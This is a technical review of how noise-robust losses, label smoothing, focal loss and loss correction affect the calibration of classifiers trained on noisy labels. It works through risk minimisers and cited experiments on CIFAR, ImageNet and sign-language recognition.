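Olmin and Lindsten call a loss robust if every minimiser of its expected value on clean labels also minimises its expected value on noisy ones. They prove that no robust loss is strictly proper (proposition 3.4). The expected value of a strictly proper loss is minimised only by the true class probabilities, which are g for clean labels and g̃ for noisy ones. If the loss were also robust, g would have to minimise its expected value on noisy labels too, which is impossible unless the noise leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The proof requires a model flexible enough to represent both g and g̃, and the result applies to all robust losses, symmetric or not.

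A model can be calibrated without matching g at every input, so a loss that is not strictly proper could still produce a calibrated model. Olmin and Lindsten therefore define a weaker requirement, that every risk minimiser must be calibrated, whatever the data distribution. No symmetric loss meets this requirement, according to their proposition 3.5.

The argument assumes two classes. A symmetric loss then has one best output for all inputs where class 1 is more likely, and another for the rest. Suppose the first output is 0.9 and class 1 is correct for 90% of those inputs, so the output is calibrated. If the task becomes harder because every true probability moves a fifth of the way towards 0.5, class 1 is still more likely for the same inputs. The output therefore stays at 0.9, but class 1 is now correct for only 82% of them.

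Charoenphakdee and colleagues had found the same limitation three years earlier. Their theorem 8 covers symmetric two-class losses that depend only on the model's score multiplied by the label, coded as −1 or 1. It assumes that the loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that its minimiser picks the more probable class. The best score then has a fixed size and is positive if class 1 is more likely than not and negative otherwise, so the true probability cannot be recovered from it. They therefore caution against symmetric losses when a system must decline to answer if it is unsure.

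A classifier trained with a symmetric loss can still learn to rank inputs if it is trained on pairs of examples, one from each class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, with most common symmetric losses, this training ranks inputs correctly by their probability of class 1. The ranking doesn't give the probabilities themselves or show where the probability is 0.5, so it can't be used to identify the least certain inputs.

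Proposition 3.5 still allows a symmetric loss to produce calibrated confidence on some datasets. If every input belongs to one class with certainty and the network always predicts that class, a confidence of 1.00 is correct. The confidence is miscalibrated when inputs are ambiguous or the network makes mistakes.

Losses outside the symmetric class have the same problem. Suppose that one dataset contains blurred photographs with true probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and that 40% of its labels are wrong. A second dataset has no wrong labels, but its photographs are so poor that their true probabilities equal the noisy posterior of the first, with 0.43 for "cat". The recorded labels have the same distribution in both datasets, so any loss computed only from predictions and recorded labels has the same minimiser for both. Since the right confidence in "cat" is 0.70 for the first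 dataset and 0.43 for the second, no such loss can give the right confidence for both without further information about the noise.

Cross-entropy is right for the second dataset. A robust loss has the same minimiser for the first dataset's noisy labels as for its clean ones, so that minimiser must be wrong on at least one of the two datasets, even when all labels are correct.

Several losses outside the symmetric class illustrate this:

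- **A loss based on mutual information.** Olmin and Lindsten examine a loss that is robust to symmetric noise without meeting the symmetry condition. With two classes, its best output is 1 if class 1 is more likely for this input than it is overall, and 0 otherwise. The same outputs with the classes swapped have an equally low loss.
- **Asymmetric losses.** Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, use a wider class that includes the symmetric losses. Its definition requires the best prediction to give a probability of 1 to the most common label. These losses are therefore overconfident on ambiguous inputs by definition. Hu and Ma assume that every input has exactly one correct class, in which case that prediction is right.
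- **Generalised and symmetric cross-entropy.** Neither loss is strictly proper, and neither is robust in the strict sense, because noise changes its minimiser. For the blurred photograph, generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5 would lead to a confidence of 0.84 on clean labels and 0.76 on noisy ones.

### Small gradients with many classes

In practice, a network may end up far from the risk minimiser. At the start of training, it gives every class a probability of about 1/K. Cross-entropy then pushes up the logit of the recorded class by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class, and this is nearly 1. Generalised cross-entropy multiplies this push by p^q, and mean absolute error multiplies it by 2p. Both factors are small when p is small, which protects a trained network from wrong labels but also weakens the push from correct labels at the start of training.

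The table gives the initial push as a fraction of the push under cross-entropy:

| Loss | 10 classes | 100 classes | 2,731 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.042 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.0039 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0007 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (0.1, 1.0) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

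Larger training steps could compensate if generalized cross-entropy weakened the push equally for all examples, but it weakens the push most for examples whose labels have low probability. With 2,731 classes and q = 0.7, an example whose label has reached a probability of 0.5 gets a push almost 80 times as strong as one whose label is still at its starting probability. Under cross-entropy, the first example's push would be half as strong as the second's. Training with generalized cross-entropy therefore mostly reinforces what the network has already learned and makes little progress on the rest. Symmetric cross-entropy is less affected because its cross-entropy term always contributes a fraction α of the normal push.

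Training with mean absolute error works much less well with 100 classes than with 10. In experiments by Lemire Paquin and colleagues, networks trained with it on the original CIFAR-10 labels reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 they reached only 16.7%, compared with 77.3%. A network this inaccurate is far from minimising the loss, so its confidence could be too low, even though a network that did minimise the loss would be overconfident. In Olmin and Lindsten's MNIST experiment, mean absolute error seemed to resist memorisation, but this result also depended on where training started.

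### Accuracy and calibration in sign-language recognition

Shitara and Ochiai compared the losses on a task with far more classes. They trained networks on ASL Citizen, which has 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs in American Sign Language, and replaced 10% or 20% of the training labels at random. They kept the validation labels clean, and the test videos showed people who were not in the training data. Their main network, ST-GCN, recognises signs from the positions of the body's joints. They trained it three times for each loss and noise rate, and measured ECE with 15 equal-width bins.

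| Loss | Accuracy, 10% noise | ECE, 10% noise | Accuracy, 20% noise | ECE, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.3% ± 0.9 | 0.32 | 36.2% ± 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 51.8% ± 1.9 | 0.31 | 46.2% ± 4.3 | 0.37 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 50.6% ± 3.4 | 0.27 | 44.8% ± 3.7 | 0.24 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across runs. Without added noise, cross-entropy reached 58.5% accuracy, and the ECEs were 0.25, 0.28 and 0.29, in the order of the table.

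Both robust losses clearly improved accuracy at 20% noise. This is likely because the model trained with cross-entropy memorised more of the wrong labels, as there are only about 30 videos per sign, including those for validation and testing. The risk minimisers do not explain the improvement, because under symmetric noise the minimiser of cross-entropy also predicts the right class.

The accuracies of the robust losses also varied much more between runs. At 20% noise, the accuracy of generalised cross-entropy ranged from 43.7% to 51.1%, so its 1.4-point lead over symmetric cross-entropy could easily be chance. Even runs with the same seed differed by up to 9.4 points for symmetric cross-entropy, because the GPU calculations were not exactly repeatable. Generalised cross-entropy beat cross-entropy by 18.9 points in a single run that Shitara and Ochiai had used to choose the settings, but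 by only 10.0 points in the three new runs.

Small gradients do not fully explain this variation. The initial gradient factor was almost the same in this experiment (0.042) as in an earlier one on CIFAR-100 (0.040), but the standard deviations were 4.3 and 0.27 points, respectively.

The most accurate loss at 20% noise also had the highest ECE, so Shitara and Ochiai conclude that accuracy and calibration trade off. They suggest symmetric cross-entropy as a possible compromise for applications such as sign dictionaries, which show users the confidence. This ranking may be unreliable for two reasons.

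The generalised cross-entropy runs used q = 0.1 at 10% noise and q = 0.4 at 20%, so the higher ECE at 20% may come from the change in q rather than from the noise. In the single runs used to choose the settings, raising q from 0.1 to 0.4 at 10% noise increased the ECE from 0.26 to 0.35, and q = 0.7 increased it to 0.48. This fits the risk minimiser, which becomes more confident as q rises.

The average ECEs also come with no measure of spread, and the spread may be large. The single run with cross-entropy at 20% noise had an ECE of 0.13, less than half the average of 0.28 in the three later runs. The 0.04 difference between cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy is small by comparison.

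The study also doesn't report whether the networks were overconfident or underconfident. For generalised cross-entropy at 20% noise, an accuracy of 46% and an ECE of 37 percentage points are compatible with any mean confidence between 9% and 83%. A classifier cannot be underconfident by more than its accuracy, because its confidence cannot fall below zero. In three single runs with generalised cross-entropy, the ECE was higher than the accuracy, so some of the error must come from overconfidence. In the clearest case, the accuracy was 29.4% and the ECE was 43.5 points, at least 14 of which must come from overconfidence.

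Choosing the settings by accuracy alone can make calibration much worse. At 20% noise, symmetric cross-entropy with the chosen weights of (0.1, 1.0) had an accuracy of 40.3% and an ECE of 0.284 in a single run. With weights of (6.0, 0.1), the accuracy was 39.2% and the ECE was 0.028. The second setting looks far better for someone who needs usable confidences, although one run per setting is weak evidence. Accuracy has to be checked too, because a run with weights of (6.0, 1.0) had an ECE of 0.0001 even though its training had collapsed. The network gave nearly the same probability to every sign and was right less than 0.2% of the time.

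A setting that worked on one network could also fail on another. At 20% noise, ST-GCN reached an accuracy of only 29% with q = 0.1 but did well with q = 0.4. SPOTER, a transformer that also uses joint positions, failed to converge with q = 0.4 but worked with q = 0.1. Symmetric cross-entropy with weights of (0.1, 1.0) trained all three networks in the study successfully at every noise rate.

### Robust losses from 2025 and 2026

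Designers of robust losses still judge them mainly by accuracy. Three recent papers propose five new losses in total, and their main experiments report accuracy but not ECE, log loss or Brier score. The formulas for these losses still allow some predictions about confidence.

Kurucu and colleagues add mean absolute error to a modified cross-entropy, whose strength depends on a number μ that the network learns during training. At μ = 0 the loss is cross-entropy plus mean absolute error, and at μ = 1 only mean absolute error and a constant remain. For the blurred photograph, the confidence that minimises the expected loss is 0.59 at μ = 0 and 1.00 at μ = 1. In their CIFAR-10 runs, μ moved towards 0 on clean labels and close to 1 when 60% or 80% of the labels were wrong, so near-certain predictions minimise the loss on the noisiest datasets. At 80% noise, accuracy was 57.3%, the highest in their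 comparison, but a network that fully minimised the loss would be overconfident by more than 40 percentage points.

The two losses of Hu and Ma are asymmetric, so their minimisers also have a confidence of 1.00. Training with the first, BEF, gave an accuracy of 87.5% on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 58.1% for cross-entropy. If the BEF network had a confidence of 1.00 on every prediction, its ECE would be 12.5 points. On CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, its accuracy was 56.5%, so its ECE would be 43.5 points. These ECE values assume the minimiser's confidence, and the trained networks may have been less confident.

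Lemire Paquin and colleagues propose two new losses that range between the unhinged loss and mean absolute error. One, α-MAE, is a weighted sum of the two, and the other is the symmetric part of generalised cross-entropy. The unhinged loss can fall without limit as the logits grow, so in most experiments they rescale the logit vector to length 1. This also limits confidence, because the softmax can then give no class more than 0.24 with ten classes, or 0.027 with 100. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, α-MAE had an accuracy of 92.6%, so confidences read directly from the rescaled logits would be at least 68 points too low. A temperature far below one could correct much of this.

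Lemire Paquin and colleagues also show that part of the accuracy advantage of robust losses depends on tuning. When they chose the weight decay separately for each loss, cross-entropy reached 69.7% on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. It reached only 58% in the comparisons by Hu and Ma and by Kurucu and colleagues, which also used an eight-layer network. The robust losses were still well ahead with separate tuning, with α-MAE reaching 88.2%.

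Anyone who chooses a noise-robust loss for its accuracy has to measure the trained network's calibration separately and compare it with that of a network trained with well-tuned cross-entropy, after fitting a temperature to each. Before temperature scaling, the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy shows whether a network is closer to the loss's overconfident minimiser or still undertrained.

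## Training with label smoothing or focal loss

Label smoothing and focal loss both keep a network from becoming very confident. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) counts them among the most popular ways to improve the calibration of image classifiers during training. On clean data they often help, because they offset the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. But a network trained on noisy labels may already be underconfident, in which case they increase its calibration error.

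### The confidence that label smoothing aims for

Label smoothing takes a share α of each label and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the label "cat" becomes 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for every other class. α is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

Cross-entropy weights −ln f_k by the label's entry for class k, so the expected loss depends only on the average label. The average recorded label is the noisy posterior g̃, and smoothing turns it into (1 − α) g̃ + α/K. Because cross-entropy is strictly proper, this average is also the risk minimiser:

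f = (1 − α) g̃ + α/K

With clean labels, g̃ equals g, and smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers the probability of "cat" for the blurred photograph from 0.70 to 0.64. With unlimited data, smoothing would therefore make an otherwise calibrated network underconfident.

Label smoothing helps when data are limited and overfitting makes the network overconfident. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) notes that in this case ordinary cross-entropy approaches its minimum only as the logits grow without limit. With smoothed labels, the loss on a training example is lowest at a confidence of 0.91 and rises above that.

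Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, showed how large the benefit can be on datasets without added noise:

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary labels | ECE, smoothed labels | ECE, ordinary labels and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 points | 2.4 points (α = 0.05) | 2.1 points |
| ImageNet | 7.1 points | 3.5 points (α = 0.1) | 2.2 points |

The networks trained on ordinary labels were overconfident, and their best temperatures were 1.9 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 on ImageNet. Label smoothing improved calibration about as much as temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 and somewhat less on ImageNet, although the researchers hardly tuned the smoothing strength α there.

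### Symmetric noise already smooths the labels

In the redraw convention, symmetric noise turns the clean posterior into (1 − ε) g + ε/K. This is the label smoothing formula with ε in place of α. With ten classes and a noise rate of ω = 0.4, ε = 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.44, so the noise acts on average like smoothing of strength 0.44, more than four times the usual maximum.

Smoothing the noisy labels again with α = 0.1 gives the true probabilities a weight of 0.9 × 0.556 = 0.5 and spreads the remaining 0.5 evenly across the classes. The cat's probability becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.40. Cross-entropy alone gives 0.43, so smoothing increases the underconfidence from 27 to 30 points.

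The equivalence holds only on average. Noise gives each training image one label that is either right or wrong, whereas smoothing gives every image the same mixture of its recorded label and a uniform guess. The difference matters once a network memorises individual labels. Without smoothing, its confidence approaches 1. With smoothing, it approaches 1 − α + α/K. The table compares the two situations for the blurred photograph, assuming that the network keeps predicting "cat" and is right 70% of the time:

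| α | Confidence at the risk minimiser | Signed gap | Confidence after memorisation | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | −27 points | 1.00 | +30 points |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | −30 points | 0.91 | +21 points |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | −33 points | 0.82 | +12 points |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | −40 points | 0.64 | −6 points |

The same α can therefore improve or worsen calibration, depending on when training stops. Smoothing may also slow memorisation, which would keep the network nearer the underconfident side of the table for longer.

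### Experiments with smoothing under noise

Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, trained networks on images with 20% symmetric noise. A 32-layer network's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1% to 60.7% on CIFAR-100 when they added smoothing with α = 0.1. On ImageNet the gain was at most 0.7 points. For CIFAR-100 they also measured how the network treated its mislabelled training images and how well it was calibrated on clean test images:

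| α | Mislabelled images assigned to their true class | Mislabelled images assigned to their recorded class | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 17.9% | 11.1 points |
| 0.1 | 48.6% | 12.3% | 10.8 points |
| 0.2 | 53.0% | 8.3% | 15.6 points |

The first two columns of results show that smoothing reduced memorisation, but calibration did not improve along with accuracy. The ECE was 0.3 points lower at α = 0.1 and 4.5 points higher at α = 0.2. The researchers describe the first change as an improvement, but it is too small to support that, especially as they report no spread between runs.

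They also do not report the signed gap, so smoothing could have turned overconfidence from memorised labels into underconfidence of about the same size.

The risk minimiser predicts the same class with and without smoothing, so it doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues split the smoothed loss into the ordinary loss and a penalty. For linear models, this penalty is lowest when all weights are zero, so smoothing shrinks the weights. In a small two-class example, flipping 5% of one class's labels moved the decision boundary towards that class, and smoothing gradually moved it back.

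However, shrinkage alone does not always change predictions. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) show that smoothing in two-class least-squares classification multiplies the whole solution by 1 − α, which shrinks every score but leaves every predicted class the same. In deep networks, reduced memorisation is a more likely reason for the higher accuracy. In the paper's experiments on image classification and reward modelling, no robust method was best throughout, and the choice depended on the task, the measure and the validation data.

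### Negative smoothing

If noise smooths the labels too much, a negative α can undo it. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *To Smooth or Not?*, study this method. When the best model for clean labels needs no smoothing, they show that the rate that recovers it from labels with symmetric noise is

α = −ωK/(K − 1 − ωK)

For ten classes and 40% noise, this smoothing rate is −4/(9 − 4) = −0.8. The cat then gets a probability of 1.8 × 0.433 − 0.08 = 0.70, the dog 1.8 × 0.211 − 0.08 = 0.30, and each of the other classes 1.8 × 0.044 − 0.08 = 0. Negative smoothing thus restores the clean probability of every class.

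The right smoothing rate for noisy labels is higher if some positive smoothing would be best with clean labels. If the best rate with clean labels is 0.1, the right rate for the noisy labels in this example is −0.62, and it becomes positive only when the noise rate is below 9%.

The method's weaknesses are that it requires knowing the noise rate and that it can make the loss fall without limit. With α = −0.8, the label "cat" becomes 1.72 for the cat and −0.08 for every other class, so lowering the other probabilities reduces the loss. If the network gives the recorded class a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally, the loss on that example is −6.6. At 0.999999 it is −11.5. With unlimited data, the examples labelled with the other classes offset this effect exactly. But a network that memorises each label separately can reduce the loss this way on every example, so its confidence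 goes to 1 even if α is correct.

Even with unlimited data, overestimating the noise can leave the expected loss without a minimum. This happens at α = −1, where the average smoothed label for each of the eight impossible classes is −0.011. Wei and colleagues observed the effect on a small two-class dataset with 10% noise. The average loss was 0.20 at the correct smoothing rate of −0.25, close to the 0.18 they obtained with clean labels, but fell to about −61,900 at a rate of −1.5.

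Their image experiments report accuracy:

| α | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 60% noise | CIFAR-100, 40% noise | CIFAR-100, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 87.1% | 81.5% | 74.2% | 54.3% | 41.6% |
| 0 | 85.1% | 80.4% | 75.3% | 48.0% | 38.1% |
| −0.8 | 88.5% | 81.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| −6 | 88.9% | 84.5% | 77.4% | 57.7% | 46.5% |

Positive smoothing still helped in most columns, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, where negative smoothing raised it. The pattern depends on the kind of noise. With 20% class-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, α = 0.4 gave 90.5% accuracy and α = −6 gave 89.7%.

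At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy was highest with α = −6, far below the −0.8 that restores the probabilities. Choosing α by accuracy could therefore harm calibration, and the main comparisons do not report ECE, which would show this.

Wei and colleagues write that negative smoothing gives higher confidence on correct predictions and lower confidence on wrong ones, but this doesn't show better calibration, because they measure confidence in the true class. When a prediction is wrong, a low value means only that the true class got little probability. The network may still have given 0.99 to the wrong class it predicted.

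Networks can also be hard to train with negative smoothing. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, report that even small negative coefficients led to very low accuracy or failed training on ordinary labels. Wei and colleagues recommend training with cross-entropy first and then switching to negative smoothing. For noisy labels, they tried both this and using negative smoothing from the start, and reported whichever result was better, which may explain why they had more success.

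### What focal loss aims for

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more certain of the recorded label. If p is the probability of that label, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ ln p

where γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the loss is a hundredth of the cross-entropy when p is 0.9, but still 81% of it when p is 0.1. Its inventors wanted object detectors to concentrate on difficult examples. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) later reported that it also gave better calibration than cross-entropy, with or without label smoothing, across several datasets and networks.

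Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, worked out its risk minimiser. Let q_k be the frequency of label k for a given input and f_k the predicted probability. The rate at which the loss for label k falls as f_k rises is

s(f_k) = (1 − f_k)^γ / f_k − γ (1 − f_k)^(γ−1) ln f_k

At the minimum, q_k × s(f_k) must be equal for all classes, by the same argument as for generalised cross-entropy. Since s falls as f_k rises, a class with a higher frequency must have a higher predicted probability. Focal loss therefore ranks the classes by frequency, so it is classification-calibrated.

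However, the probabilities that minimise focal loss are usually wrong. Suppose two classes have frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3, and γ = 1. If the network predicts these frequencies exactly, q_k × s(f_k) is 0.55 for the first class and 1.06 for the second. Moving some probability to the second class lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum at about 0.62 and 0.38. Focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. Its minimiser is correct only in special cases, such as when the label is certain or all possible labels are equally likely.

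Solving the same condition for q gives a map from the outputs back to the label frequencies:

q_k = (1/s(f_k)) / Σ_j (1/s(f_j))

Suppose there are two classes, γ = 1, and the network outputs 0.70 and 0.30. Then 1/s is 1.273 for the first class and 0.283 for the second, so the true probability of the first is 1.273/1.556 = 0.82. The map needs no held-out data and never changes the predicted class.

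With noisy labels, the frequencies it recovers are those of the recorded labels. The table shows the confidence that minimises each loss for the blurred photograph:

| Loss | Clean labels | 40% symmetric noise | Signed gap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.43 | −27 points |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.40 | −30 points |
| Focal loss, γ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −30 points |
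| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | −37 points |

Applying the map to either focal-loss output in the noisy column raises the confidence to 0.43, not 0.70.

### Overconfidence at low scores

Focal loss can lead to underconfidence or overconfidence. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, apart from the special cases, the minimiser is underconfident whenever its highest score is above 0.5, and always with two classes. But it is overconfident when its highest score is below a threshold that depends on γ. For γ = 1, it is overconfident below e^(−2), or about 0.135, and underconfident above e^(−1), or about 0.37. Between these values, the direction depends on the other scores.

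Such low top scores require many classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes, gives one of them a probability of 0.10 and divides the rest equally among the others. With γ = 1, the map returns a true probability of 0.09, so the network is overconfident by one percentage point. Komisarenko and Kull (2024) state in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* that the map never lowers the highest probability, but this calculation is a counterexample. For most classifiers, the exception is too small to matter.

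### Why the wrong target can give the right confidence

A loss that is minimized by the wrong probabilities can still produce good ones on a test set. To explain this, Komisarenko and Kull split focal loss into the map above, which usually raises confidence, followed by a proper loss. Training with focal loss is then the same as training with a proper loss on a network with an extra fixed layer at the end. The proper loss drives the output of that layer towards calibration on the training data, but users read the probabilities before the layer, which are less confident.

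Focal loss offsets the overconfidence that overfitting causes on new data. According to Komisarenko and Kull, models trained with cross-entropy usually need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 to correct their outputs, while the focal map for common values of γ resembles temperature scaling at 0.4 to 0.5. The product of the two temperatures is about 1, so the outputs of a model trained with focal loss need little further correction.

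For two classes, the map is almost identical to temperature scaling with 1/T = 0.95γ + 0.85. At γ = 1, this gives a temperature of 0.56 and turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.82, as above. With three or four classes, even the best-matching temperature can give probabilities that differ from the map's by up to 8 percentage points when γ is large.

The two effects match only for some combinations of γ, network and dataset. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the temperature that gave the lowest log loss was 1.59 for cross-entropy, 1.05 for γ = 1, 0.75 for γ = 3 and 0.49 for γ = 7. Focal loss with γ = 1 therefore needed almost no correction, while the larger values of γ made the network underconfident.

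Other experiments support this account, because the best strength grows with the amount of overfitting. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that γ = 0 gave the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 for a network with 8 layers, γ = 1 for 20 layers and γ = 2 for 110 layers. When they trained the largest network on a tenth of the data, γ = 3 was best. On most of 30 additional datasets, cross-entropy was better than focal loss. Wang and colleagues found that the best strengths of both label smoothing and focal loss fell with more CIFAR-10 training data.

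### Focal loss on noisy labels

Very few studies seem to have tested focal loss calibration under label noise. Charoenphakdee and colleagues, Komisarenko and Kull, and Wang and colleagues all used the datasets' ordinary labels in their experiments. Predictions about heavy noise therefore rest mostly on theory and indirect evidence.

The closest substitute is an experiment in which Charoenphakdee and colleagues combined focal loss with label smoothing of 0.1, which with ten classes is equivalent on average to 9% symmetric label noise. A moderate γ had lowered the ECE of their largest network on CIFAR-10 without smoothing, but once smoothing was added, the ECE rose sharply as γ increased. Applying the map removed most of this rise. Smoothing had presumably already corrected the overconfidence that focal loss would otherwise have offset. A network trained on noisy labels and stopped early is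 in a similar position, except that it could still memorise its wrong labels with further training.

Focal loss may also encourage memorisation of wrong labels. It multiplies the cross-entropy gradient on the recorded class's logit by p × s(p), where p is the predicted probability of that class and s(p) is the absolute slope of the focal loss with respect to p. With γ = 2, this factor is 0.41 for a correctly labelled image with p = 0.6 and 1.19 for a mislabelled one with p = 0.05. The mislabelled image's influence relative to the correctly labelled one is therefore almost three times what it is under cross-entropy. Generalised cross-entropy reduces that relative influence.

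If the network memorises wrong labels, the lower target of focal loss does not prevent overconfidence, because the loss for an example with a single fixed label keeps falling until p = 1. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the loss is instead lowest at p = 0.91.

### Recalibration after training

Wang and colleagues compared the losses before and after temperature scaling, using a 32-layer network trained on ordinary labels. They found that smoothing and focal loss lost most of their advantage:

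| Loss | CIFAR-10, ECE before | CIFAR-10, ECE after | CIFAR-100, ECE before | CIFAR-100, ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.4 points | 1.0 points | 19.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Label smoothing | 2.7 points | 2.5 points | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Focal loss | 3.0 points | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |

They chose α and γ using the ECE on the test data before scaling, which favours the two regularised losses in the "before" columns but not necessarily in the others. Focal loss also reduced accuracy, from 64.6% to 60.4% on CIFAR-100.

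They attribute this to the losses removing information about which examples are hard. With cross-entropy, training images that the network learned early had larger logits than those it learned late. With smoothing, the logits of both groups fell in almost the same narrow range, and temperature scaling cannot separate examples that have the same confidence. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) similarly describes smoothing as lowering the confidence of all predictions.

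Müller and colleagues found a related loss of information in 2019. Smoothing pulled the training images of each class into a tight cluster at equal distances from the other classes. This largely erased information about how much an individual image resembled each of the other classes, which is the information that makes the dog more likely than a lorry for the blurred photograph. In their translation experiment, smoothing improved the ECE, but the model trained without it had a lower log loss at every temperature they tried.

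The risk minimisers lose no information. If α is known, subtracting α/K from the smoothed posterior and dividing by 1 − α recovers the noisy one. The damage must therefore come from training on limited data.

Later results on focal loss are mixed. Komisarenko and Kull used a 50-layer network and fitted a temperature to every model. After scaling, focal loss with γ = 3 had an ECE of 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.0 for cross-entropy. On TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with small images, focal loss had an ECE of 2.2 points and cross-entropy 5.6. Focal loss also had a lower log loss on both datasets, so its advantage there is not specific to ECE. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy was better on both measures.

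The two studies differ in network size, training length, bin type and how they chose γ, and neither shows which difference matters. *h-calibration* (2025) reviews such training methods and calls their effect on calibration controversial. It cites several reports that smoothing and focal loss make networks harder to recalibrate, and others that focal loss causes underconfidence.

All these comparisons used ordinary labels. Under heavy label noise, the choice of loss should depend on whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. If a network trained with cross-entropy is underconfident on clean validation examples (a negative signed gap), label smoothing or focal loss will probably make it more so. Smoothing with a small α may still be worth trying for its accuracy, provided the log loss after temperature scaling is no worse than with plain cross-entropy.

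## Correcting the loss with an estimate of the noise

Most of the losses so far contain no information about how the labels went wrong, so they can't reliably produce the right confidence. Loss correction adds this information by building the noise matrix T into the training loss. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) describe two versions in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. Forward correction changes the prediction before the loss is computed, and backward correction changes the loss itself. With the right matrix, both are meant to produce a confidence of 0.70 for the blurred photograph in the running example.

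### Forward correction

Forward correction treats the network's output f as an estimate of the clean probabilities. Each training step then has three parts:

1. The network computes f from the input.
2. The program converts f into probabilities for the recorded label. The probability of recording class j is Σ_i f_i T_ij.
3. It computes the cross-entropy between these converted probabilities and the recorded label.

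After training, users read f directly and leave out the conversion.

Suppose the network gives the blurred photograph its clean posterior, 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the converted probability of "cat" is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.044 = 0.433, which is the fraction of such photographs labelled "cat". The expected loss is 1.80, the lowest possible. If the network instead outputs the noisy posterior, the conversion applies the noise a second time and the expected loss is 1.88.

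The general argument needs a strictly proper loss and an invertible matrix. With a strictly proper loss, the risk is lowest only when the converted probabilities equal the noisy posterior g̃. Because the matrix is invertible, different clean probabilities always lead to different noisy ones. The clean posterior g is therefore the only output that the conversion turns into g̃, so it is the only risk minimiser.

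### Backward correction

Backward correction replaces the loss for the recorded label with a weighted sum of the losses for all labels, leaving the prediction unchanged. The weights are the entries in the recorded label's row of T⁻¹. In the running example, the recorded class has weight 1.72 and each of the other nine has weight −0.08. Negative label smoothing with α = −0.8 uses the same weights, so it is a special case of backward correction.

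These weights cancel the noise on average. A true cat is labelled "cat" 60% of the time and something else 40%, so the average weight on the cat loss is 0.6 × 1.72 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 1. For the dog loss it is 0.044 × 1.72 − 0.956 × 0.08 = 0. The expected corrected loss therefore equals the expected loss on true labels for every prediction, not only the best one. With a strictly proper loss, the minimiser is again g. With mean absolute error, the minimiser would still have a confidence of 1.00, because backward correction removes the effect of the noise but not the loss's own bias.

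As with negative smoothing, a network that memorises its labels can lower the corrected cross-entropy without limit. The weights also grow with the noise, to 8.2 and −0.8 at a noise rate of 80%, so small errors have large effects. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix, which represents noise-free labels, before inverting it. In the running example, giving the identity matrix a weight of one quarter is the same as assuming 30% noise instead of 40%, so the loss is more stable but corrects for less of the noise.

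Their experiments favour forward correction. The table gives accuracies for residual networks under class-dependent noise, where the percentage is the share of an affected class's labels that turn into a similar class:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0% | 53.6% | 63.5% | 17.1% |
| Backward, true matrix | 84.4% | 74.3% | 53.8% | 36.8% |
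| Forward, true matrix | 89.9% | 87.6% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated matrix | 86.4% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 90.1% | 77.6% | 64.2% | 15.9% |

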